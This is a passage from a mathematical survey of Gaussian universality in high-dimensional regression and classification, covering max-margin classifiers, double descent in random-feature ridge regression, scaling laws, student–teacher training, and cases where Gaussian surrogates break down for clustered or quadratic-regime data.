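The same difficulty arises for ordinary logistic regression once some θ classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying that θ by a larger number always reduces the logistic loss, so there is no minimiser of bounded norm. Gradient descent increases the length of θ indefinitely, while its direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier maximises the smallest value of y_i·x_iᵀθ, and the maximum is the margin:

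κ̂(X) = max_{‖θ‖≤1} min_i y_i·x_iᵀθ.

*Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) proved that the difference between the margins for the true features and the Gaussian surrogate tends to zero in the proportional regime. This does not follow directly from the theorem for average losses, because the margin depends on the worst example, and changing one of the n examples could in principle change it completely.

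A natural way to turn the margin into an average is to measure how badly the examples miss a target margin κ:

V(κ) = min_{‖θ‖≤1} (1/n) Σ_i max(0, κ − y_i·x_iᵀθ)².

V(κ) is zero exactly when the margin is at least κ. For each κ > 0 its value is universal, but to prove this Montanari and colleagues first had to show, by a leave-one-out argument, that the minimiser is delocalised. Universality bounds the margin from above, because if V(κ) stays away from zero for the surrogate, it also does so for the true features, and neither margin can reach κ. It does not give a lower bound, because a value close to zero need not be exactly zero. For example, 10⁻⁶·κ² is uniformly close to zero for κ between 0 and 1, but it would correspond to a margin of zero rather than 1.

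To exclude this, they rewrite the margin using convex duality:

κ̂(X) = min_a ‖Σ_i a_i·y_i·x_i‖,

where the weights a_i are non-negative and sum to one. The examples with positive weight at the minimum are the support vectors. Equal weights a_i = 1/n give a length of at most ‖X‖/√n, which is bounded. On the other hand, with high probability the length is at least c_1√n·‖a‖ − c_2 for every choice of weights, where c_1 and c_2 are positive constants. The minimising weights therefore satisfy ‖a‖ ≤ c/√n for another constant c. Weights that sum to one over k examples have norm at least 1/√k, so at least n/c² examples are support vectors. The margin behaves like an average over a fixed share of the data, and no handful of examples controls it.

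A short calculation completes the argument. Let θ be the minimiser in V(κ). By the duality formula and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

κ̂(X) ≥ Σ_i a_i·y_i·x_iᵀθ ≥ κ − Σ_i a_i·max(0, κ − y_i·x_iᵀθ) ≥ κ − c·√V(κ).

So a small V(κ) forces the margin to be nearly κ. If the surrogate's margin converges to κ*, then V(κ) tends to zero for every κ below κ* and stays positive for every κ above it. V(κ) behaves the same way for the true features, so their margin also converges to κ*.

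Earlier work calculated κ* for the Gaussian model and, for each value of n/d, the ratio p/d above which κ* becomes positive. The same threshold now applies to random features, which make the training data separable with a fixed margin when p/d exceeds it. In the separable regime, the maximum-margin vector is also delocalised and its test error is universal.

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a nonlinear activation with two bounded derivatives, for which σ(G) and σ″(G) have mean zero. By integration by parts, the second condition is equivalent to a_2 = 0, so every odd activation with bounded derivatives satisfies both. The labels are random, and the probability that y = 1 must vary continuously with the signal, which excludes labels equal to the sign of βᵀz. Montanari and colleagues believe their proof would work without the two mean-zero conditions, and earlier simulations with ReLU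 features also support universality in that case.

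## What does this imply about how over-parameterised models generalise?

Two models with equal training losses can have very different test errors, and a model that interpolates has a data-fit term of zero whatever its test error. Suppose there are n examples and p = 2n independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and each label is exactly xᵀβ for a vector β of length one. The training rows span a random subspace with half the dimensions of the feature space, so β splits into a part β_1 inside the subspace and a part β_2 orthogonal to it, each with squared length close to 1/2. Any θ of the form β_1 plus a vector orthogonal to the training rows fits every label, and its test error is ‖θ − β‖².

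The vectors β, β_1 and β_1 − β_2 therefore all interpolate, and none is longer than 1. Their test errors are 0, about 1/2 and about 2, compared with 1 for predicting zero on every input.

To learn about test errors, researchers apply universality to a slightly altered training problem.

### Turning a minimum into a test error

Let F(θ) be the average training loss plus the penalty, as before, and let R(θ) be the test error of θ. For a small number s, define

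L_s = min_θ [F(θ) + s·R(θ)].

We can't run this as an algorithm, because R is unknown in practice. But once W is fixed, R depends only on θ, so it acts as another penalty, and the universality argument applies to L_s as it did to the training loss L_0. With squared loss, R depends only on second moments, so it is the same function for the true features and the Gaussian surrogate. For other losses, the two versions of R are close whenever θ lies in a domain of Gaussianity.

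Inserting θ̂ into the altered objective gives L_s ≤ L_0 + s·R(θ̂) and L_{−s} ≤ L_0 − s·R(θ̂). For s > 0, rearranging these gives

(L_s − L_0)/s ≤ R(θ̂) ≤ (L_0 − L_{−s})/s.

The earlier problem has one example, one feature and x = y = λ = 1. If fresh examples also have x = y = 1, then R(θ) = (1 − θ)² and L_s = (1 + s)/(2 + s). With s = 0.1, the inequality bounds the test error between 0.238 and 0.263. The true test error is 0.25, which is also the derivative of L_s at s = 0.

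Suppose that for every small s the surrogate's L_s converges to a limit ℓ(s). By universality, L_s for the true features converges to the same limit, so the same two bounds hold for both problems. If ℓ is differentiable at s = 0, both bounds approach ℓ′(0) as s shrinks, so both test errors converge to ℓ′(0).

In the opening example, L_s is not differentiable at s = 0 if we restrict θ to length at most 1. It is 0 for positive s but close to 2s for small negative s, so the inequality only shows that the test error lies between 0 and 2.

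### Conditions for equal test errors

Hu and Lu perturb the objective with two simpler terms,

τ_1·θᵀΣθ + τ_2·μ1βᵀWθ.

The derivatives of the minimum with respect to τ_1 and τ_2 give the limits of the variance v of the fitted prediction on a fresh input and the prediction's covariance c with the signal. Because θ̂ is delocalised and independent of the fresh input, this prediction and the signal are jointly Gaussian in the limit by the central limit theorem, so v and c determine the test error.

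A negative τ_1 makes the added term concave, so Hu and Lu keep |τ_1| small enough for the penalty's strong convexity to outweigh this concavity. This works for almost all W because ‖W‖ is bounded.

If f is the teacher and o is a function applied to the prediction, such as the sign in a classification problem, both test errors converge to

E[f(G_1) − o(c·G_1 + √(v − c²)·G_2)]²,

where G_1 and G_2 are independent standard Gaussian variables. When f and o are both the sign function, the share of misclassified examples is arccos(c/√v)/π. A correlation of 0.9 between prediction and signal, for instance, gives an error rate of about 14%.

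Besides the assumptions for the training loss, this result requires that the surrogate's perturbed minimum has a limit with partial derivatives at zero and that v is nonzero. It gives no convergence rate for the test error.

Saeed and Montanari cover losses that are not convex. Assuming that all allowed θ lie in a domain of Gaussianity, they prove that the difference between the two test errors tends to zero under any one of these conditions on the surrogate:

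- The loss is convex, the penalty is strongly convex, the constraint set has the form h(θ) ≤ constant for a convex function h, and the surrogate's training loss and test error both converge.
- The training loss converges, and any θ whose test error differs from some value ρ by a fixed amount has a training objective above the minimum by a fixed amount.
- The limit of L_s is differentiable at s = 0.

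The condition involving ρ suits a non-convex objective that curves upwards around its minimiser, because moving far enough from the minimiser to change the test error also raises the objective. All three conditions concern only the Gaussian problem, so we can verify them with existing methods for Gaussian data. Without such conditions, test errors can differ even when training losses agree.

### The range of test errors among interpolators

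An over-parameterised model usually has many minimisers, which rules out the condition involving ρ. Saeed and Montanari instead study near-interpolators, the allowed θ with F(θ) ≤ t for a small t. Let ρ(t) be the limit of the lowest test error among the surrogate's near-interpolators. Increasing t admits more vectors, so it cannot raise ρ(t).

If the surrogate has an exact interpolator with probability tending to one and ρ is continuous at t = 0, the lowest test error among near-interpolators of the true features tends to ρ(0) as n → ∞ and then t → 0. The same argument works for the highest test error. Neither result requires a convex loss.

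In the opening example, these two extremes are 0 and 2. They stay the same if we replace the Gaussian features with random signs, provided that β is delocalised and the constraint on θ keeps θ delocalised too.

The theorem does not determine where in this range a training algorithm ends up. For squared loss, gradient descent started at θ = 0 converges to the shortest interpolator, which is β_1 in the example. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with nonlinear random features. It uses an activation with μ0 = μ1 = 0 and μ2 = 1, such as a suitably shifted and scaled |t|, so the surrogate features are pure noise with identity covariance. The labels are xᵀβ plus noise of variance τ², with β pointing in a random direction.

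For p > n, they proved that the test error, apart from the fresh label's own noise, tends to

‖β‖²·(1 − n/p) + τ²/(p/n − 1)

when the problem grows first and the ridge penalty then goes to zero. This is exactly the formula for independent features, and at p = 2n without noise it gives the value 1/2 again. The input dimension d does not appear in it. In simulations with n = 200, the noise term followed the same curve for d = 100, 200, 300 and 400.

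Although an interpolator's training residuals are all zero, the training data still contain information about its test error. With a ridge penalty, the leave-one-out residual equals the training residual divided by 1 − h, where h is the ordinary leverage. Both the numerator and the denominator are proportional to λ, so their ratio survives as λ goes to zero. Hastie and colleagues use this to write the leave-one-out error of the shortest interpolator as

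(1/n) Σ_i [(K⁻¹y)_i / (K⁻¹)_ii]², with K = XXᵀ.

For independent features and a positive penalty, they proved that the leave-one-out error converges to the test error.

### The double-descent curve

Mei and Montanari calculated the limiting test error for ridge regression. As p increases, this error falls, then rises to a peak at p = n, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

The table gives values of their formula for ReLU features, n = 3d and a linear target βᵀz with variance 1, as λ goes to zero. Label noise of variance τ² adds τ² times the last column. Neither column includes the noise in the fresh label.

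| p/n | Test error without label noise | Added per unit of noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.43 |
| very large | 0.028 | 0.32 |

With noise of variance 0.5, the total error is 1.12 at p = n/2 and 0.26 at p = 10n. The error at p = n/2 is higher than predicting zero everywhere would give.

The test error diverges at p = n even without label noise, and the surrogate explains why. Its features are noisy measurements of z, so some share q of the variance of βᵀz lies beyond the reach of any linear predictor. For p < n, the fit is ordinary least squares with noise of variance q, and its test error is

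q/(1 − p/n).

With ζ² = μ1²/μ2², which is 2.75 for ReLU, q satisfies

q = 1/(1 + ζ²·(p/d)/(1 + ζ²q)).

At p = n/2, q is 0.31 and the factor 1/(1 − p/n) is 2, so the test error is 0.62. At p = n, q has fallen to about 0.15, but the factor is infinite. Below the peak, increasing p therefore improves the features but makes the fit less stable. In this example, the lowest test error to the left of the peak is about 0.62, near p = n/2.

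For p > n, the fit is the shortest of many interpolators, and extra features allow a shorter one. Mei and Montanari plotted (p/d)·‖θ̂‖², which rises up to the peak, falls beyond it and then levels off. They also proved that both columns of the table decrease as p grows beyond the peak. In ordinary linear regression with independent features, however, the noiseless error of the shortest interpolator increases with p, as we saw from the term 1 − n/p. Each new feature there brings another unknown coefficient, whereas a new random feature is another measurement of the same d inputs.

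A small penalty removes the divergence. In the example without label noise, λ = 0.003 reduces the test error at p = n from infinity to 0.58, and the best value, λ ≈ 0.08, reduces it to 0.26. When Mei and Montanari chose the best λ separately for each p, their calculated test error curves had no peak and decreased steadily as p grew.

In their theorem, λ stays fixed while n, p and d grow, and only then goes to zero. They conjecture that the minimum-norm interpolator has the same limiting error, which would require exchanging the order of the two limits.

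### Nonlinearity as a built-in penalty

Why can a model that fits noisy labels almost exactly still predict well? When p is much larger than n, the noise parts of different examples' surrogate features are nearly orthogonal. Leaving the mean aside, this gives

XXᵀ + nλI ≈ p·[μ1²ZZᵀ/d + (μ2² + nλ/p)·I],

where Z is the matrix of inputs. The right-hand side is, up to the factor p, the matrix for ridge regression directly on the inputs, with penalty coefficient

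(d/n)·(μ2² + nλ/p)/μ1².

This coefficient stays positive when λ = 0. For ReLU features and n = 3d, it is 0.121. Ridge regression on the raw inputs with this penalty has a test error of 0.028, the last value in the table. The nonlinear remainder of the activation has the same effect as an explicit penalty. Hastie and colleagues credit Webb (1994) and Bishop (1995) with the idea that noise in the inputs acts like a ridge penalty.

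The fitted prediction is the sum of a part that is linear in the input and a part μ2ξᵀθ̂. On the training data, the second part fits the residual of the linear part, including label noise. A θ̂ with ‖θ̂‖² of order n/p is enough for this, because p random features provide many nearly independent directions. A fresh input has a new ξ, so the same coefficients add noise with variance of order n/p to its prediction. Memorising label noise in this way therefore adds little test error when p is much larger than n.

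Sometimes the built-in penalty is all the regularisation the model needs. For ridge regression on d independent inputs, Hastie and colleagues give the best penalty as (d/n) times the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. The built-in penalty is (d/n)·μ2²/μ1². In the limit of very large p, any extra penalty therefore makes predictions worse if

signal variance / noise variance ≥ μ1²/μ2².

Otherwise, some positive λ helps. The nonlinear part of the target counts as noise here. Mei and Montanari proved that such a threshold exists, and their expression for it simplifies to this ratio. It is 2.75 for ReLU, 1.75 for the sign function and about 13 for tanh. Tanh has the highest threshold because it is nearly linear and adds little noise of its own, so the labels must be cleaner for interpolation to be optimal.

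Hastie and colleagues found the same behaviour in a linear model with noisy features, x_j = w_jᵀz + u_j, where both terms have variance 1. Their theoretical curves for n = 20d had the lowest test error at large p and vanishing λ, even though the labels were noisy (signal-to-noise ratio 100).

### Scaling laws

In the proportional regime, the test error usually converges to a positive constant. When the error can go to zero, a scaling law describes how fast it falls as the amount of data grows. The test-error formula that Defilippis and colleagues proved and Wu and colleagues restate makes it possible to calculate this rate, because it allows feature maps with infinitely many eigenfunctions.

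Let s_k be the eigenvalues of the feature map, and let b_k be the coefficients of the target function in the corresponding eigenfunctions. The formula is simplest when p is very large. First, find the positive number ν that solves

Σ_k s_k/(s_k + ν) + (nλ/p)/ν = n.

The fit recovers the part of the target in directions with s_k well above ν and misses the part in directions with s_k well below it. With

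Υ = (1/n)·Σ_k s_k²/(s_k + ν)²,

the test error, apart from the fresh label's own noise, is close to

[Σ_k ν²b_k²/(s_k + ν)² + τ²Υ]/(1 − Υ).

The built-in penalty appears here too, because ν stays positive when λ = 0. For ReLU features in the proportional regime, d directions have eigenvalue μ1²/d, and a very large number of tiny eigenvalues add up to μ2². With n = 3d, these values again give 0.028 and 0.32, the entries in the last row of the table.

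For scaling laws, theorists often assume power laws:

s_k = k^(−α) with α > 1, and b_k² = k^(−1−2αr) with r > 0.

A larger r means a smoother target. Suppose that r ≤ 1, the labels are noisy and the fit resolves the first K directions. With enough features, the directions it misses contribute an error of order K^(−2αr), and the noise it fits contributes about K/n. Balancing the two gives K = n^(1/(1+2αr)) and a test error of order

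n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)).

This is also the minimax rate, the best rate any method can guarantee over all targets of this smoothness. With α = 2 and r = 1/2, for instance, K is n^(1/3) and the error falls like n^(−2/3).

In this example, p only has to grow like n^(1/3), so a model with far fewer features than examples attains the best exponent. More features do no harm if λ is chosen well. But if p exceeds n and λ vanishes quickly, the fit resolves about n directions, so the noise term K/n stops shrinking. The model then nearly interpolates the noisy labels, and its test error does not go to zero.

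The small eigenvalues account for the difference from the ReLU example, where they add up to μ2² however large n is. Under the power law, the eigenvalues beyond the n-th sum to only about n^(1−α), so the built-in penalty shrinks as the amount of data grows. Whether over-parameterised models can safely interpolate therefore depends on the spectrum of the features as well as their number.

### Training on another model's labels

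Wu and colleagues apply the same methods to a two-stage problem. A teacher model learns from n noisy labelled examples, and a student model then learns only from the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs. Both use ridge regression on random features. They model the problem on an experiment by Burns and colleagues (2023), in which GPT-4 learned from the weaker GPT-2's labels and outperformed it.

If the teacher's penalty and number of features are optimal, no student can improve on its exponent, but a student can improve on a badly tuned teacher. With α = 2 and r = 1/2 again, a teacher with at least n features and almost no penalty resolves about n directions and fits the noise in all of them, so its test error does not shrink as n grows. Suppose a student is trained on the teacher's predictions for n fresh inputs instead of true labels. If it has at least n^(1/3) features and a penalty that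 limits it to about n^(1/3) directions, it fits little of that noise, and its error falls like n^(−2/3), the minimax rate.

Besides overfitting to noise, a student can correct errors that arise because the teacher has too few random features. These errors depend on the teacher's particular draw of weights. If r > 1/2, a wider student can average out some of them and achieve a better exponent, even when the teacher's own labels were free of noise. Earlier, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) found that training on a teacher's labels could not improve the exponent in unpenalised linear regression.

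Wu and colleagues prove these exponents for their formula for the student's test error, but their theorem connecting the formula to the actual error is weaker than the one for a single model. For a single model, the gap between the formula and the actual test error is a small fraction of the test error. For the student, the bound on this gap is roughly the inverse square root of the smallest number of samples or features, however small the student's error is. In the example above, the bound shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2), while the predicted error shrinks like n^(−2/3), so the theorem does not confirm that the actual error shrinks at the predicted rate.

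They conjecture that a proportional bound also holds for the student. In simulations with Gaussian features in 20,000 dimensions, averaged over 25 runs, the formula closely matched the measured errors. In one of these simulations, the teacher's error stayed flat while the student's fell at the minimax rate. The formula also matched student errors for tanh features, and for erf features on MNIST images, neither of which the theorem covers.

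### Several random layers

A deep random-feature model passes the input through several random layers and trains only the last layer. Schröder and colleagues proved that its test error is universal for ridge regression when the target is built from the same random layers as the model. They conjecture that universality also holds for other convex losses and other targets, and support this with simulations.

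Their surrogate applies the linear-plus-noise replacement at each layer. If Σ_1 is the covariance of one layer's centred outputs, rescaled to variance 1, and V holds the next layer's random weights, the next covariance is approximately

μ1²VᵀΣ_1V + μ2²I.

Each layer applies a linear map to its input and adds its own noise. With ReLU layers centred and rescaled in this way, 73% of a feature's variance is linear in the input after one layer and about 54% after two. In the proportional regime, adding random layers therefore does not help a linear fit learn nonlinear targets. It makes the features noisier, which increases the built-in penalty.

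### Networks with trained first layers

Real networks train all their layers, so the theory applies most directly to networks so wide that training barely moves the weights from their random starting values. Fitting such a network amounts to regression on neural tangent features. Hastie and colleagues give this regime as their reason for studying linear models.

A network that leaves its first layer random needs many features to fit nonlinear targets. Mei and Montanari cite a result by Ghorbani and colleagues that applies when the number of features p lies between d^k and d^(k+1), with a small margin in the exponents, where d is the input dimension. Even with unlimited data, such a model can fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k. With 1,000 input dimensions, fitting general quadratic functions takes on the order of a million features.

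Training the first layer can avoid this limitation by turning the weight vectors towards the directions the teacher depends on. *High-dimensional asymptotics of feature learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a single gradient step on W in the proportional regime, followed by ridge regression on the resulting features. The step is close to a rank-one matrix, which turns the weight vectors towards the linear part of the teacher.

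Their results depend on the size of the step:

- If the step's operator norm is comparable to that of W, a Gaussian surrogate still describes the trained features. They predict better than the initial random features, but no better than the best linear function of the input.
- If the step is larger by a factor of about √p, ridge regression on the trained features can learn nonlinear parts of some targets that depend on a single direction, and can outperform a wide range of random-feature and kernel methods.

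The change appears in the covariance between the features and the label. With random weights, the label's quadratic part contributes a_2b_2(w_jᵀβ)² to this covariance for feature j, which is negligible because w_jᵀβ is only of order 1/√d. The smaller step keeps w_jᵀβ at that order, but the larger step can raise it to order one, and the squares of the contributions then add up to order p. A w_jᵀβ of order one also violates Hu and Lu's condition that every weight vector be nearly orthogonal to β.

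In *A theory of non-linear feature learning with one gradient step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied step sizes that lie between these two cases and grow as a power of the sample size. They proved that the trained feature matrix then contains several rank-one components, each corresponding to a polynomial feature of a particular degree. Larger steps add higher degrees, and these components determine how the limiting training and test errors differ from those of the untrained features.

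The row-by-row replacement argument does not apply when the model is trained repeatedly on the same data. The weights W then depend on the training inputs, so the rows of X are no longer independent, even with W held fixed.

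## When do two moments fail to determine the result?

A Gaussian surrogate with the same mean and covariance as the features can give the wrong result even when W is fixed and the examples are independent. The earlier counterexamples, with scaled coordinate vectors and random signs, paired unusual features or losses with special constraints. The surrogate also fails in more ordinary problems, usually because the fit puts substantial weight on a direction in which the features are not Gaussian.

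### More examples and features than in the proportional regime

In the quadratic regime, n and p grow like d². The covariance between the features and the quadratic part of a label f(βᵀz) vanishes in the proportional regime but not in this one, so the fit can learn quadratic functions. For ReLU, a_2² is about 0.080, so quadratic terms make up 88% of the variance μ2² that acts as noise in the proportional regime.

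Wen and colleagues show what goes wrong with an example that needs no random weights. The features are all the quadratic polynomials of a Gaussian input: (z_i² − 1)/√2 for each coordinate and z_iz_j for each pair. We can arrange the d(d + 1)/2 coefficients in a symmetric matrix B so that the prediction is

(zᵀBz − tr B)/√2,

and its variance is the sum of the squared entries of B. If b_1, …, b_d are the eigenvalues of B, rotating the input turns the prediction into

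b_1h_2(G_1) + … + b_dh_2(G_d),

where the G_k are independent standard Gaussian variables and h_2 is the Hermite polynomial of degree two. When many eigenvalues have similar sizes, this sum is nearly Gaussian. When one eigenvalue dominates, the sum keeps the shape of h_2(G), a centred chi-squared variable that never falls below −0.71 and has a long right tail.

A prediction of variance 1 has fourth moment 3 + 12·Σ_k b_k⁴, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable of the same variance. This is 3.24 when d = 50 and the eigenvalues have equal size, and 15 when only one eigenvalue is nonzero. By a theorem of Nualart and Peccati, a sequence of variance-one polynomials built from Hermite terms of one fixed degree converges to a Gaussian if and only if the fourth moment tends to 3.

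Now suppose that the label is itself a noiseless quadratic polynomial with coefficient vector θ* of length one, and fit it by ridge regression. Wen and colleagues find that θ̂ = αθ* + θ̂⊥, where α is a number and the matrix form of θ̂⊥ has vanishing operator norm. On a fresh input, θ̂⊥ therefore contributes Gaussian noise, while αθ* contributes a copy of the label. If θ* spreads over many eigenvalues, the prediction is Gaussian. If the label depends on a single direction, say y = h_2(s) with s = βᵀz, the prediction behaves like

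α·h_2(s) + ‖θ̂⊥‖·G.

The Gaussian surrogate depends on the choice of signal, and here neither choice works for every loss. If s is the signal, its covariance with the features is zero, so the surrogate features contain no information about the label. If h_2(s) is the signal, the label becomes Gaussian. This preserves the covariance between features and label, which is enough for squared loss, but it changes the label's distribution, raising the probability of a positive label from 0.32 to 0.5.

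### The simulation with four pairs of losses

Wen and colleagues tested the surrogate with Gaussian labels against ReLU features, with d = 50, n = 1,250 (half of d²) and a ridge parameter of 0.001 in their scaling. They compared two labels that lead to the same Gaussian surrogate. The single-index label was 1 + 2h_2(s) + h_3(s). The random-polynomial label replaced h_2(s) and h_3(s) with random combinations of all the Hermite polynomials of the same degree. They trained with squared loss or hinge loss and tested with squared loss or 0–1 loss, which counts misclassified examples.

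The surrogate predicted the test error correctly for all four pairs of losses with the random-polynomial label, but with the single-index label it did so only when both were the squared loss.

The Gaussian surrogate can fail to predict training results as well as test errors. With squared training loss, the training loss agrees with the surrogate's however we measure the test error. With other training losses, the fit itself depends on the chi-squared part. In a second experiment, with d = 50 and n = 1,125, Wen and colleagues drew random labels with probabilities given by a logistic function of a cubic polynomial in s, and recorded how often some θ classified every training example correctly. Over 60 trials per setting, the number of features at which perfect classification became possible differed from the surrogate's prediction.

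### Keeping a few non-Gaussian features

The repair is to leave the troublesome direction alone. For a label that depends on s, the corrected surrogate for feature j is

a_0 + a_1(w_jᵀβ)·s + a_2(w_jᵀβ)²·h_2(s) + (Gaussian part).

The Gaussian parts of the p features are independent of s and have the covariance that remains after removing the terms in s and h_2(s). The rule that generates the label is unchanged. Wen and colleagues call this the conditional Gaussian equivalent model because the features are jointly Gaussian given s. If the label depends on m directions, the model keeps m(m + 1)/2 non-Gaussian variables, which are the quadratic polynomials in those directions. For m = 2, the three variables are h_2(s_1), h_2(s_2) and s_1s_2.

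Other quadratic terms multiply s by a coordinate perpendicular to β. In a prediction they add up to s·vᵀz for some vector v, and the proof shows that the length of v tends to zero for the fitted coefficients. The cubic terms in s are also negligible because the squares of their coefficients (w_jᵀβ)³ sum to only about 15p/d³. When n and p grow like a higher power of d, the surrogate must include higher-degree polynomials.

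The corrected model can still be solved. Once s is fixed for every example, the Gaussian comparison inequalities apply to everything else and reduce the problem to an optimisation over a number of scalars that does not grow with d. The model's predictions matched the simulations for the single-index label with all four pairs of losses. They also matched the number of features needed for perfect classification.

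### The two-phase replacement proof

Hu and Lu's replacement argument requires ‖W‖ to be bounded. In the quadratic regime, ‖W‖ grows like √d, so predictions are no longer sub-Gaussian uniformly in θ, and the feature covariance has about d diverging eigenvalues. Wen and colleagues still replace one example at a time, but they go through the dataset twice.

The first pass replaces the terms of degree three and higher, in both features and labels, with Gaussian variables. The central limit theorem for this pass requires every fitted coefficient to be at most about d^(−1/4). To verify this for the coefficient θ̂_j, the proof compares the minimum losses with and without feature j. Because the ridge penalty is strongly convex, a small difference between these minima forces θ̂_j to be small. The proof must also bound the coefficient vector θ̂ along the directions with diverging eigenvalues.

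The second pass replaces the quadratic terms other than those in the signal directions. It requires the matrix

Σ_j θ̂_j·w_jw_jᵀ,

restricted to directions perpendicular to β, to have vanishing operator norm. This is the condition from the polynomial example that no single eigenvalue dominates. It is hard to verify because the fit could in principle favour any of infinitely many directions. For each unit vector v, the proof removes v from all inputs and weight vectors, refits the model and compares the results, and then makes the bound uniform over v.

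Each exchange changes the expected training loss by at most about 1/(n·d^c), where c is a small positive constant that the theorem does not specify, so the total change is of order d^(−c).

The theorem assumes a convex loss with three bounded derivatives and a polynomial activation whose linear coefficient a_1 shrinks like a power of 1/d. The paper describes the condition on a_1 as technical and says that squared loss needs only minor adjustments. The simulations with ReLU and hinge loss fall outside these assumptions, so the evidence for the corrected surrogate in those cases is numerical.

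### Clustered inputs

Images of different objects form clusters, which a single Gaussian describes poorly. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) studied feature vectors drawn from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, with labels that depend on a linear signal θ*ᵀx. Using the replica method, they found that one centred Gaussian gives the right training and test errors if all clusters have the same covariance and θ* is uncorrelated with the cluster means. They also assumed a ridge penalty and a loss and label rule that are symmetric under a change of sign.

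Pesce and colleagues also calculated the errors of ridge regression when θ* does correlate with the means, using two clusters with means ω and −ω and identity covariance within each. Compared with standard Gaussian features, the data-fit term and the test error change by the same factor. For instance, if ω and θ* are the same unit vector, the labels have no noise, n = 1.2p and λ = 0.58, both are 11% lower.

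Two moments still determine the result for squared loss here, provided the covariance includes the separation between the clusters. With equally likely clusters, the overall covariance of the features is I + ωωᵀ rather than I, and putting it into the standard formula for Gaussian ridge regression reproduces the corrected expression exactly. A single Gaussian with this covariance is generally not enough for logistic loss, because the distribution of a prediction with weight on ω has two peaks. In simulations with p = 500 and n = 600, Pesce and colleagues found that logistic regression also departed from their single-Gaussian prediction, but that prediction again left out the separation.

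Even for squared loss, the mean and covariance can fail to determine the training loss when clusters have unequal covariances. The earlier example, in which each x is either 0 or √2 times a standard Gaussian vector, is an extreme case of such a mixture, and its ridge training loss differed from the Gaussian value.

The training loss becomes universal again when the penalty vanishes, n exceeds p and the labels are θ*ᵀx plus noise of variance τ². Least squares then fits the signal exactly and leaves the part of the noise that lies outside the p-dimensional column space of X. The data-fit term is therefore

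τ²·(1 − p/n)

on average for any X with linearly independent columns, whatever the distribution of its entries. The test error has no such protection. With n = 4p, the data-fit term is 0.75τ² for both the zero-or-√2 features and Gaussian ones. The test error, apart from the fresh label's own noise, is about τ²/2 for the former and τ²/3 for the latter.

Pesce and colleagues saw this pattern in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, a standard collection of small photographs, with labels from a random linear teacher. For the raw pixels and two fixed transformations of them, the training error followed the Gaussian formula, but the test error clearly deviated from it. When they passed CIFAR-10 or either of two other image collections through a random nonlinear layer before the regression, both errors matched the formula.

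### A Gaussian for each cluster

If one Gaussian is too crude, we can use a separate Gaussian for each cluster. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) proves that this mixture has the same limiting training loss as the original data, provided that θᵀx is close to Gaussian within each cluster, uniformly over the allowed θ. The label may depend on the cluster as well as on linear signals. The proof uses Saeed and Montanari's continuous path and applies the central limit theorem separately to each cluster.

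They tested the surrogate on images from a generative network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in ten categories. They computed 1,176 random tanh features from each image's 784 pixels and fitted labels that separated odd-numbered from even-numbered categories. A mixture of ten Gaussians with matching means and covariances gave nearly the same training and test errors for both ridge and logistic regression. They prove that the condition holds within clusters for random features of a Gaussian mixture, but not for images from a trained network.

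The condition can fail, as Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, show. For labels y = ±1, their feature vectors are

x = Σ_k (c_k·y + e_k)·v_k,

where the v_k are fixed vectors and the e_k are independent symmetric noises of variance 1. Only a fixed number of the c_k are nonzero, and the corresponding factors are called informative. The matched mixture surrogate replaces every e_k with a Gaussian variable.

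On a fresh example, the fitted prediction behaves like a multiple of y, plus Gaussian noise, plus a weighted sum of the noises e_k of the informative factors. The many uninformative factors combine into Gaussian noise whatever their distributions, but training gives each informative factor a weight that does not vanish. Mai and Liao conclude that the training and test accuracies match those of the mixture surrogate if and only if the informative noises are Gaussian.

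Suppose there is one informative factor, with c_1 = √2 and e_1 = ±1. The factor is 2.41 or 0.41 when y = 1 and −2.41 or −0.41 when y = −1, so its sign always identifies the class. In the matched Gaussian mixture, even the best possible rule misclassifies 7.9% of examples.

Mai and Liao trained classifiers on both kinds of data with p = 200 and applied them to the same new examples. With squared loss and n = 100, the two classifiers' predictions had indistinguishable distributions. With the squared hinge loss max(0, 1 − yv)² and n = 600, the distributions were very different.

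So squared loss produces an equally good classifier from either dataset, but it cannot use the shape of the informative noise. In another experiment with n = 800 and p = 200, one of two informative factors had random-sign noise. When each loss used its best penalty, logistic loss was more accurate than squared loss on this data but not on the matched Gaussian mixture.

For squared loss, the surrogate has the right training loss because the row argument relies only on second moments and concentration of the leverage. Its accuracy can still be wrong, even on the training data, because accuracy depends on how often predictions have the wrong sign.

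### General non-Gaussian features

We don't need to identify clusters or factors in advance to use the formula that Yaakoubi and colleagues derived in April 2026. The prediction for a fresh x behaves like mᵀx plus independent Gaussian noise, where m is the average of θ̂ over training sets, so any non-Gaussian shape comes from mᵀx.

They also calculate where m points. Suppose that x is the sum of a structured part, which lies in a subspace F and determines the label, and independent Gaussian noise with covariance C. With the penalty λ‖θ‖², m lies in the set

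(2λI + νC)⁻¹F

for some positive number ν. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, this set is F itself. The average fit then points into the very subspace where the features may be non-Gaussian.

The experiment with two-humped features, described earlier, used the loss (1 − η)(v − y)² + η|v − y|, which is squared loss at η = 0 and absolute loss at η = 1. The Gaussian surrogate predicted the test error at η = 0 but not for positive η. In a classification task on MNIST digits, an error formula based on Gaussian predictions also failed.

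Two steps in the derivation are heuristic: the conjectured extension of a Gaussian comparison theorem mentioned earlier, and the assumption that projections of θ̂ onto fixed directions are asymptotically Gaussian. They prove only that θ̂ concentrates, meaning that any function of θ̂ with slope at most one fluctuates by about 1/√n. They also assume a twice-differentiable loss, which excludes the absolute-loss part of the experiment.

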